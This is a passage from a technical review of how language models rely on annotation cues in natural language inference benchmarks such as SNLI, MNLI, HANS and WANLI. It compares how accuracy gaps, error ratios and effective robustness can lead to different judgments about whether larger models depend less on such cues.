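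The results with the nouns deleted show that the models can use the cues. All eight models keep more of their performance on the MNLI-style items than on the other items. Among the MNLI-style items, performance falls 11 to 28 points less on those the hypothesis-only classifier gets right than on the rest. This difference is statistically reliable for seven of the eight models, including the hosted models, which had shown no such pattern on MNLI.

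These findings are compatible if a model falls back on a cue only when it can't work out the label. It rarely needs to do this on intact items, so the cues hardly affect the score. Damaged items make the inference difficult or impossible, so the score mostly reflects whatever cues remain. A report could therefore conclude that large models no longer depend on the cues if it gave only the intact scores, or that they still do if it gave only retention.

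Neither result shows what happens when a cue and the premise disagree. The cue-free items contain no negated contradictions, but they also weren't designed to mislead a model by putting "not" in an entailment. A model that tends to predict contradiction whenever "not" appears could score well on both styles. Testing for this tendency requires rewritten premises like those of Srikanth and Rudinger.

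The comparison between styles is also imprecise. With about 150 items in each style, a single model's two retention figures must differ by roughly 17 points to stand out from chance. When nouns are deleted, only Qwen and the two OLMo models show a difference that large. The agreement among all eight models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they answered the same items. Cue-free hypotheses are also longer, so keeping only nouns and verbs may leave more text.

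Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also acknowledge that most items have a label from only one volunteer, and that none of the volunteers was a native speaker of English. They note that they used one prompt wording per task, which could affect the absolute scores.

Items written by language models can contain cues too. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a hypothesis-only BERT trained on SNLI scored 88% on items written by GPT-4 and 72% on SNLI, so language models can exaggerate the cues that annotators leave. They can also introduce new cues. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports that a hypothesis containing the capitalised word "There" is likely to be an entailment in data from language models, but not in SNLI. A classifier trained on MNLI would miss such cues, so the cue-free items are free only of cues that were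 already known.

### Larger models on ordinary NLI benchmarks

The two OLMo models differ in size by a factor of less than five. Madaan and colleagues tested a wider range, with Llama 3.1 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and three models from the Mistral family. All six were base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The five benchmarks were SNLI, MNLI, HANS, the third round of ANLI, and αNLI, where a model picks the more plausible of two explanations.

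Larger models did better on nearly every benchmark, but only with worked examples in the prompt. Without examples, all six models did poorly on every benchmark except αNLI. A single example helped a lot, and the gains levelled off at around ten. None of the six passed 70% on ANLI. Newer models do better on ANLI as a whole. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, averages 75.2%, though that includes the easier first round.

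The advantage of size also depends on how long the models have trained. Madaan and colleagues trained models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. After 2 trillion tokens, the larger model was well ahead of the smaller one, which was still at chance on SNLI, MNLI and HANS. The released Llama 3.1 8B, which trained for much longer, is clearly above chance. Comparing the models only at 2 trillion tokens would therefore overstate the advantage of size for fully trained models.

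Disputed labels, by contrast, can make a large model's advantage look smaller. Madaan and colleagues read 40 of the MNLI items that the 405-billion-parameter model got wrong and found some ambiguity in every one. They then rescored the models on the MNLI items that Nie and colleagues had relabelled, using the new majority label in place of the original. The smallest Llama's accuracy rose from 49.5% to 51.0% and the largest's from 64.0% to 69.7%, which widened the gap between them from 14.5 points to 18.7. Hard subsets may hide part of a large model's advantage in the same way if they contain many disputed items.

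These results support the claim that larger models are more accurate, but models can answer SNLI and MNLI items correctly by using cues as well as by making inferences. Their answers can also be unstable when the cues are kept, as they are in the variants in *MERGE*. Prompted Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B were usually right on individual variants of items they could solve, but their scores fell more steeply than those of fine-tuned models as the test required correct answers on more of an item's variants.

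### Two sizes of Llama 3 on several shortcuts

Yuan and colleagues tested cues more directly. Besides the LLaMA2 models, they ran two sizes of Llama 3, without worked examples. The table gives HANS accuracy for non-entailed items alone and averaged over the two labels. The averages are calculated from the published scores.

| Test | 8B | 70B | 8B, with reasoning | 70B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
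| MNLI | 62.2% | 74.5% | 65.3% | 79.0% |
| MNLI with negation phrases | 51.6% | 59.7% | 52.4% | 62.1% |
| HANS subsequence, non-entailed | 48.3% | 39.9% | 75.7% | 58.2% |
| HANS subsequence, average | 68.3% | 69.8% | 61.3% | 76.1% |
| HANS constituent, non-entailed | 40.1% | 11.1% | 68.6% | 71.6% |
| HANS constituent, average | 59.6% | 47.5% | 67.0% | 60.1% |

The constituent items support Yuan and colleagues' view that larger models rely more on shortcuts when they answer directly. The 70B model's accuracy falls to 11.1% on the non-entailed items. Its average accuracy is also lower, so any gain on the entailed items doesn't make up for the loss.

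Scores on the non-entailed subsequence items are misleading on their own. With reasoning, the 70B model scores 17.5 points lower than the 8B model on these items but 14.8 points higher on average across entailed and non-entailed subsequence items, because the 8B model rejects more than half of the true entailments. The 8B model looks less biased towards entailment mainly because it is biased towards non-entailment.

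A prompted model hasn't trained on MNLI's labels, but a few worked examples from MNLI can change which answer it favours without improving the model. When OpenAI's GPT-3.5 saw three MNLI examples, its accuracy on entailed subsequence items rose from 58.6% to 91.3%, but its accuracy on non-entailed ones fell from 58.3% to 23.3%, so the average barely moved. With examples drawn from the shortcut tests instead, it scored 81.7% on entailed items and 56.3% on non-entailed ones.

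Two other tests in the collection use odder input. Adding phrases like "red is red" five times to the premise lowered GPT-4's accuracy on MNLI items from 85.6% to 67.4%. One model described such a premise as a series of repetitions and answered "neutral", overlooking the real sentence at the end. Rewriting the premises in the style of the Bible lowered GPT-4's accuracy to 70.0%, though an automatic rewrite can change the meaning as well as the style. As with the older tautology tests, these drops may come from the strange text alone.

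### Explaining every label before choosing

Prompts can also make models more robust. In *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, Honda and Oka (2025) compared three kinds of prompt, each with eight worked examples. The examples gave only the label, explained the correct label, or explained each of the three possible labels. With the third kind, the model writes an explanation for each possible label of the new item before choosing one. GPT-4o generated the explanations in the examples.

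The table shows results for examples with labels alone before the arrow and for examples with all three explanations after it. PISP consists of items whose hypotheses contain patterns that point to the wrong label.

| Model | SNLI | HANS | PISP | Stress tests | ANLI, round three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.0% → 90.3% | 88.1% → 88.9% | 77.9% → 83.8% | 78.3% → 82.4% | 61.6% → 67.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.8% → 82.7% | 86.9% → 88.4% | 80.7% → 80.3% | 84.3% → 85.6% | 64.1% → 67.1% |
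| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.2% → 84.0% | 73.1% → 85.4% | 72.9% → 83.7% | 80.5% → 82.5% | 59.5% → 67.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 85.5% → 80.5% | 81.0% → 84.5% | 71.6% → 78.4% | 74.3% → 80.2% | 61.3% → 63.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 59.6% → 66.1% | 74.7% → 81.7% | 62.7% → 68.7% | 66.0% → 68.1% | 49.9% → 49.7% |

The explanations usually helped on the harder tests, sometimes by more than 10 points. The improvement on PISP is the most relevant to annotation artifacts, because following the pattern there leads to a wrong answer. However, four of the five models became less accurate on SNLI. Honda and Oka suggest that the generated explanations differ from how SNLI's annotators assigned labels, and that ambiguous items may add to the drop in accuracy.

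This complicates any measure based on gaps between test scores. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from scoring 5.5 points higher on SNLI than on the stress tests to scoring 2.9 points lower. Of that 8.4-point change, 7.1 points come from its fall on SNLI.

Much of the benefit seems to come from reasoning of any kind. When Honda and Oka simply told GPT-4o to think step by step, it scored 66.0% on ANLI's third round, which is most of the gain from 61.6% to 67.7%. Longer reasoning also caused new mistakes. In a sample of 100 items, seven of GPT-4o's answers went from right to wrong with three explanations per example instead of one. On three of those seven items, it had relied on outside knowledge instead of the premise.

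### Models that always reason first

Grok 4.7, which cannot answer without reasoning, is the exception in the results of Talman and Chatzikyriakidis. Without nouns, it keeps 43% of its above-chance performance on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, so the large difference between the two datasets disappears. It answers about half of the items without nouns correctly on each dataset. But this result comes from one model tested on 400 items per task, and sampling error alone gives the 43% for MNLI a margin of about 12 points either way.

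It also scores surprisingly low on intact MNLI items, at 71.8% compared with 77.9% on ANLI, possibly because it applies a stricter standard than MNLI's annotators did. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) tested models on arguments where formal validity and everyday acceptability disagree. Reasoning models did much worse on these than on arguments where the two agree. Models without built-in reasoning, when prompted to reason step by step, often did better than reasoning models, even when both came from the same base model.

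The results on the newly written items fit this explanation. The volunteers for these items were told to choose "entailment" only if the hypothesis must be true, and Grok scored 98.2% on the MNLI-style items and 93.9% on the cue-free ones. If a strict standard lowers Grok's MNLI score, some of its apparent errors there are defensible, and a retention figure based on MNLI's labels is harder to interpret.

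Grok still used cues despite reasoning. When the nouns were deleted from the MNLI-style items, it lost 22.7 points less on items with a helpful cue in the hypothesis than on the rest. This difference was larger than for any other model except Mistral Large 3.

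## How accuracy, gaps and error ratios change the verdict

One set of hard-subset scores can support the view that models rely on cues less than before, about as much, or slightly more. The conclusion depends on which of these measures one uses:

- Diagnostic accuracy is a model's accuracy on the diagnostic test, here the hard subset.
- The easy–hard gap is easy accuracy minus hard accuracy.
- The error ratio is the error rate on hard items divided by the error rate on easy items.

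Suppose a model gets 20% of hard items and 5% of easy items wrong. Its gap is 15 points and its error ratio is 4. A better model that makes half as many errors on each subset has a gap of 7.5 points, but its error ratio is still 4. Both models' errors are split between the subsets in the same proportion, but someone looking only at the gap might conclude that the better model relies on cues half as much.

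### Working out the easy scores

Gupta and colleagues report in-domain and hard accuracy but not easy accuracy. The missing score follows from the other two. If *h* is the share of test items that are hard, then

in-domain accuracy = h × hard accuracy + (1 − h) × easy accuracy

and therefore

easy accuracy = (in-domain accuracy − h × hard accuracy) / (1 − h)

About a third of SNLI's test items are hard, so accuracy on the easy items is roughly 1.5 times in-domain accuracy minus half the accuracy on the hard ones. For DIIN, this gives 1.5 × 86.5 − 0.5 × 72.7 = 93.4%, which matches what Gururangan and colleagues measured.

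The table gives the formula's results for three later models. BERT and RoBERTa are the base-sized versions from the *HypoNLI* experiments, which used the same hard subset. The last row shows the best fine-tuned model in the study by Gupta and colleagues.

| Model | SNLI, in-domain | Hard | Easy | Gap | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIIN | 86.5% | 72.7% | 93.4% | 20.7 | 4.1 |
| BERT-base | 90.5% | 80.3% | 95.6% | 15.3 | 4.5 |
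| RoBERTa-base | 91.7% | 82.7% | 96.2% | 13.5 | 4.6 |
| Best fine-tuned model | 92.1% | 85.5% | 95.4% | 9.9 | 3.2 |

From DIIN to the best fine-tuned model, the accuracy gap between easy and hard items halved, from 20.7 to 9.9 points, but the ratio of hard-item to easy-item error rates fell by only about a quarter, from 27.3/6.6 to 14.5/4.6. Hard items did improve more, with errors falling by 47%, compared with 30% on easy items. But if errors on hard items had also fallen by 30%, the gap would still have narrowed to about 14 points.

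RoBERTa-base has a gap 7 points smaller than DIIN's but a slightly higher error ratio, so the two measures rank the models in opposite orders. The difference in the ratio is small enough to be due to chance, but the ratio gives no evidence that RoBERTa's errors are less concentrated on hard items.

On MNLI, the gap shrinks by three quarters from DIIN to T5-11B, while the error ratio falls by only a third, from 2.9 to 1.9.

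None of these comparisons isolates scale, because the models' pretraining differs too.

### When the in-domain tests differ

Gaps between in-domain and diagnostic accuracy can mislead even more when models have different training data, because each model then has its own in-domain test. Gupta and colleagues trained one copy of T5-11B on MNLI and another on a dataset called WANLI:

| Training data | Accuracy on its own in-domain test | MNLI-hard | Difference |
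|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 91.5% | 88.4% | −3.0 |
| WANLI | 78.3% | 79.3% | +1.0 |

The WANLI model gets about 21% of the hard items wrong, compared with 12% for the MNLI model. It seems more robust when judged by the gap between its two scores, because it does slightly better on the hard items than on its own test.

The reason lies in how Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, built the dataset:

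1. They trained RoBERTa-large on MNLI and found the quarter of the training items on which its confidence in the correct label varied most during training.
2. They grouped each of these items with four similar ones that had the same label, and prompted GPT-3 to write new pairs following the same pattern.
3. They kept the half of the new pairs on which RoBERTa's predictions varied most.
4. Two crowd workers labelled each pair and could revise it.

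For example, an MNLI pair about a 5% chance that a part is free of defects led to a new pair with the premise "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and the hypothesis "99 percent of the seats were occupied."

WANLI's test items went through the same process as its training items, so they are difficult by design. RoBERTa-large scores 75.4% on them after training on WANLI and 64.6% after training on MNLI.

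Disagreements over labels also limit how high a model can score. When the two workers chose different labels for an unrevised pair, the researchers picked one of the two at random. The workers' chance-corrected agreement was 0.60, which, given how common each label is, implies that they disagreed on about 24% of pairs. No model can predict a random choice more than half the time on average, so even an excellent model would score only about 88%. T5-11B's 78.3% is about 10 points below that. A low in-domain score also leaves less room for a drop on other tests.

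Gupta and colleagues conclude from such differences that the WANLI model is more robust on several tests, including SNLI-hard and counterfactually revised SNLI. But on these two tests it was less accurate than the best models trained on the usual datasets. It scored 74.1% and 76.2%, while they reached 85.5% and 82.9%.

It does score higher on other tests. It got 97.8% on HANS subsequence items, compared with 70.3% for the best of the accurate models trained on SNLI or MNLI, and it also did better on all three rounds of ANLI. These comparisons use the same items, so the difficulty of the in-domain test cannot explain the higher scores.

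WANLI's hypotheses also contain weaker cues to the label than MNLI's. With balanced labels and equal amounts of data, a hypothesis-only classifier scored 41.6% on WANLI and 49.6% on MNLI. However, a classifier given only WANLI's premises scored 42.9%. MNLI's premises alone cannot predict the label, because each one appears with all three labels.

The choice of reference test can change which of two models shows the smaller drop in accuracy, even when their scores are known. RoBERTa-large scored 32.4% on ANLI after training on MNLI and 41.1% after training on WANLI. If we measure each model's drop from its own in-domain test, the MNLI model drops by about 58 points (from about 90% on MNLI) and the WANLI model by 34. If we measure both drops from the WANLI test, the MNLI model drops by 32 points, slightly less than the WANLI model's 34.

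### A small gap from a weak model

Gupta and colleagues also prompted Mistral-7B with eight worked examples. It scored 63.2% on SNLI-hard, only 4.6 points below its accuracy on the whole test. By the formula above, its easy accuracy is about 70.1%, so its easy–hard gap is 6.9 points and its error ratio is 1.2. It looks much better than the best fine-tuned model on both gap and error ratio, even though the fine-tuned model's accuracy on the hard items is 22 points higher.

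This could partly reflect weaker use of cues, since a model can't learn most of the writing patterns in SNLI from eight examples. But a model that guesses at random would have no gap and an error ratio of 1, so any model that often fails at the task will tend to have a small gap. Mistral scored between 54.3% and 58.9% on the three parts of HANS, where guessing would give 50%. These scores are at most 5.4 points below its in-domain accuracy, which was only about 60%.

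The direction of the difference also varies. In another set of Mistral results from the same paper, accuracy is 46.7% on ordinary MNLI and 48.1% on MNLI-hard, perhaps because the prompt was different.

### Comparing a model with what its accuracy predicts

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) give an example in which one model falls from 80% on the ordinary test to 75% on a changed test, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second model scores higher on both tests, but its accuracy drops more. To judge its 76%, we need to know how models that score 90% on the ordinary test usually do on the changed one.

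Effective robustness measures this. One scores a range of standard models on both tests and fits a function β that predicts accuracy on the changed test from ordinary accuracy. The effective robustness of a model *f* is then

ρ(f) = accuracy on the changed test − β(ordinary accuracy)

The measure is positive if a model does better than the trend, which is a straight line fitted after converting each accuracy *a* to ln(a / (1 − a)). On this scale, going from 98% to 99% counts about as much as going from 90% to 95%, because both halve the errors. A model whose errors fall by the same proportion on both tests will therefore stay close to a line with a slope of 1.

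The six models in the *HypoNLI* experiments, from InferSent to RoBERTa-base, provide a rough trend for SNLI. A line fitted to their scores has a slope close to 1 and predicts all six hard-subset scores to within about 0.3 points. InferSent got 69.3% of the hard items right and RoBERTa got 82.7%, but both scores are what their ordinary SNLI accuracy would suggest. For the best fine-tuned model in the study by Gupta and colleagues, the line predicts about 83.3%. It scored 85.5%, so its effective robustness is about 2 points.

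The trend is based on only six models, and the best model lies just outside their range. The fit is also partly automatic, because hard items make up a third of the ordinary test. Still, the calculation suggests that most of the rise in hard-subset accuracy came with a general fall in errors.

*Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (Liu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) used effective robustness to study model size. The researchers fine-tuned five sizes of BERT on varying amounts of MNLI or SNLI, so they could compare sizes at the same in-domain accuracy. They then tested each model on the other dataset, on MedNLI (sentence pairs from medical records) and on HANS. Larger models needed fewer training items to reach a given accuracy, but at equal accuracy their average score on the other tests was almost the same. But RoBERTa models pretrained on more text, from 10 million to 1 billion tokens,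 had better average scores at equal in-domain accuracy.

This is good evidence that size alone did little for average robustness among models up to the size of BERT-large. It is weaker evidence about shortcuts, because HANS is the only one of these tests that targets a shortcut, and an average can hide a gain on it. The method may also disadvantage larger models on HANS. It matches a large model's accuracy to a small one's by training the large model on fewer items, so the large model's training data contains fewer of the rare exceptions from which models learn not to rely on the overlap shortcut.

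Effective robustness can also be high for a model of little use. The SNLI line, extended far below the accuracies of the models used to fit it, would predict about 46% for Mistral-7B on the hard items, well under its actual 63.2%. Taori and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting relative robustness, which is how much modifying a model changes its accuracy on the changed test. By their standard, a useful method should improve both.

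The choice of reference test remains a problem when training data differ. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compares image models trained on ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, with others trained on captioned photos from the YFCC collection. The YFCC models seemed more robust when the reference test was ImageNet, but switching to a YFCC test mostly reversed the result.

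Their solution is to predict accuracy on the changed test from both reference tests at once. In a similar comparison of models trained on ImageNet with models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, this cut the ImageNet models' apparent advantage on one test from 3.9 points to 0.6. The NLI equivalent would be to predict HANS or ANLI accuracy from MNLI and WANLI accuracy together.

The method also needs a reliable trend, and HANS may not have one. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* found that copies of BERT with similar MNLI accuracy generalized very differently to HANS.

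A different problem arises when one model's errors determine the test items. Taori and colleagues found a sharp bend in the trend for ImageNet-A, a set of images that ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored near chance. Among stronger models, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. Rapid progress on such a test may mean only that newer models no longer share the old model's mistakes. The SNLI hard subset shows no such bend between InferSent and RoBERTa, where each extra point on SNLI came with about 2 more points on the hard items. This is probably because fastText, the model used to select the hard items, is much weaker than these models.

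### What label errors do to each measure

Even a perfect model would have a gap if hard items were mislabelled more often than easy ones. Under the earlier assumption that 2% of SNLI labels are wrong, about 5% of hard items and 0.5% of easy ones would be mislabelled. A model that always gave the true label would then score 95% on hard items and 99.5% on easy ones. Its gap would be 4.5 points, and its error ratio would be 10, far worse than DIIN's 4.1. Its effective robustness would be slightly negative, at about half a point below the SNLI trend line.

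Label errors can therefore hide progress, especially when it is measured by the error ratio. If the models in the table are wrong on every mislabelled item, excluding those items lowers DIIN's ratio from 4.1 to about 3.8 and the best fine-tuned model's from 3.2 to about 2.4. The ratio then falls by more than a third from DIIN to the fine-tuned model, instead of by a quarter.

The real share of doubtful labels may be higher than 2%. Madaan and colleagues found that when 100 annotators relabelled items that had divided the original annotators, the majority label differed from the original for 32% of the MNLI items and 25% of the SNLI items. The relabelled items make up about 16% of MNLI's matched development set, so the changed labels amount to about 5% of it. A model that always agreed with the larger group of annotators would score about 95% against the original labels, and T5-11B already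 scores 91.5%.

Models won't necessarily get an item wrong because its label has changed, though, since they may have learned to answer as the original annotators did. In *MERGE*, only 0.7% of the SNLI items and at most 0.3% of the MNLI items were missed by every model. The practical ceiling could thus be higher than 95% for models that have picked up the annotators' habits, and those models would score higher for behaviour that the hard subset is meant to expose.

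### Matching the measure to the claim

Diagnostic accuracy is the right measure for the claim that larger models score higher on items where the cues don't help. All the models need to be given the same test, and they should differ only in size. A smaller gap is neither necessary nor sufficient for this claim.

The claim that larger models lose less on such items, relative to ordinary ones, can be measured in several ways. The easy–hard gap is the difference in accuracy in percentage points, the error ratio is the ratio of the error rates, and effective robustness is whether a model does better on hard items than other models with the same ordinary accuracy. The SNLI results show that a model can improve on one of these measures and not another. Researchers can avoid much of the confusion by publishing both easy and hard accuracy, so that readers can calculate the gap and the ratio.

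Showing that a larger model's answers stay the same when only the cue changes requires counting how often its answer changes between paired examples, such as the bamboo-stick contradiction with and without "not". No combination of the scores above can establish this, and neither consistency nor retention measures it directly.
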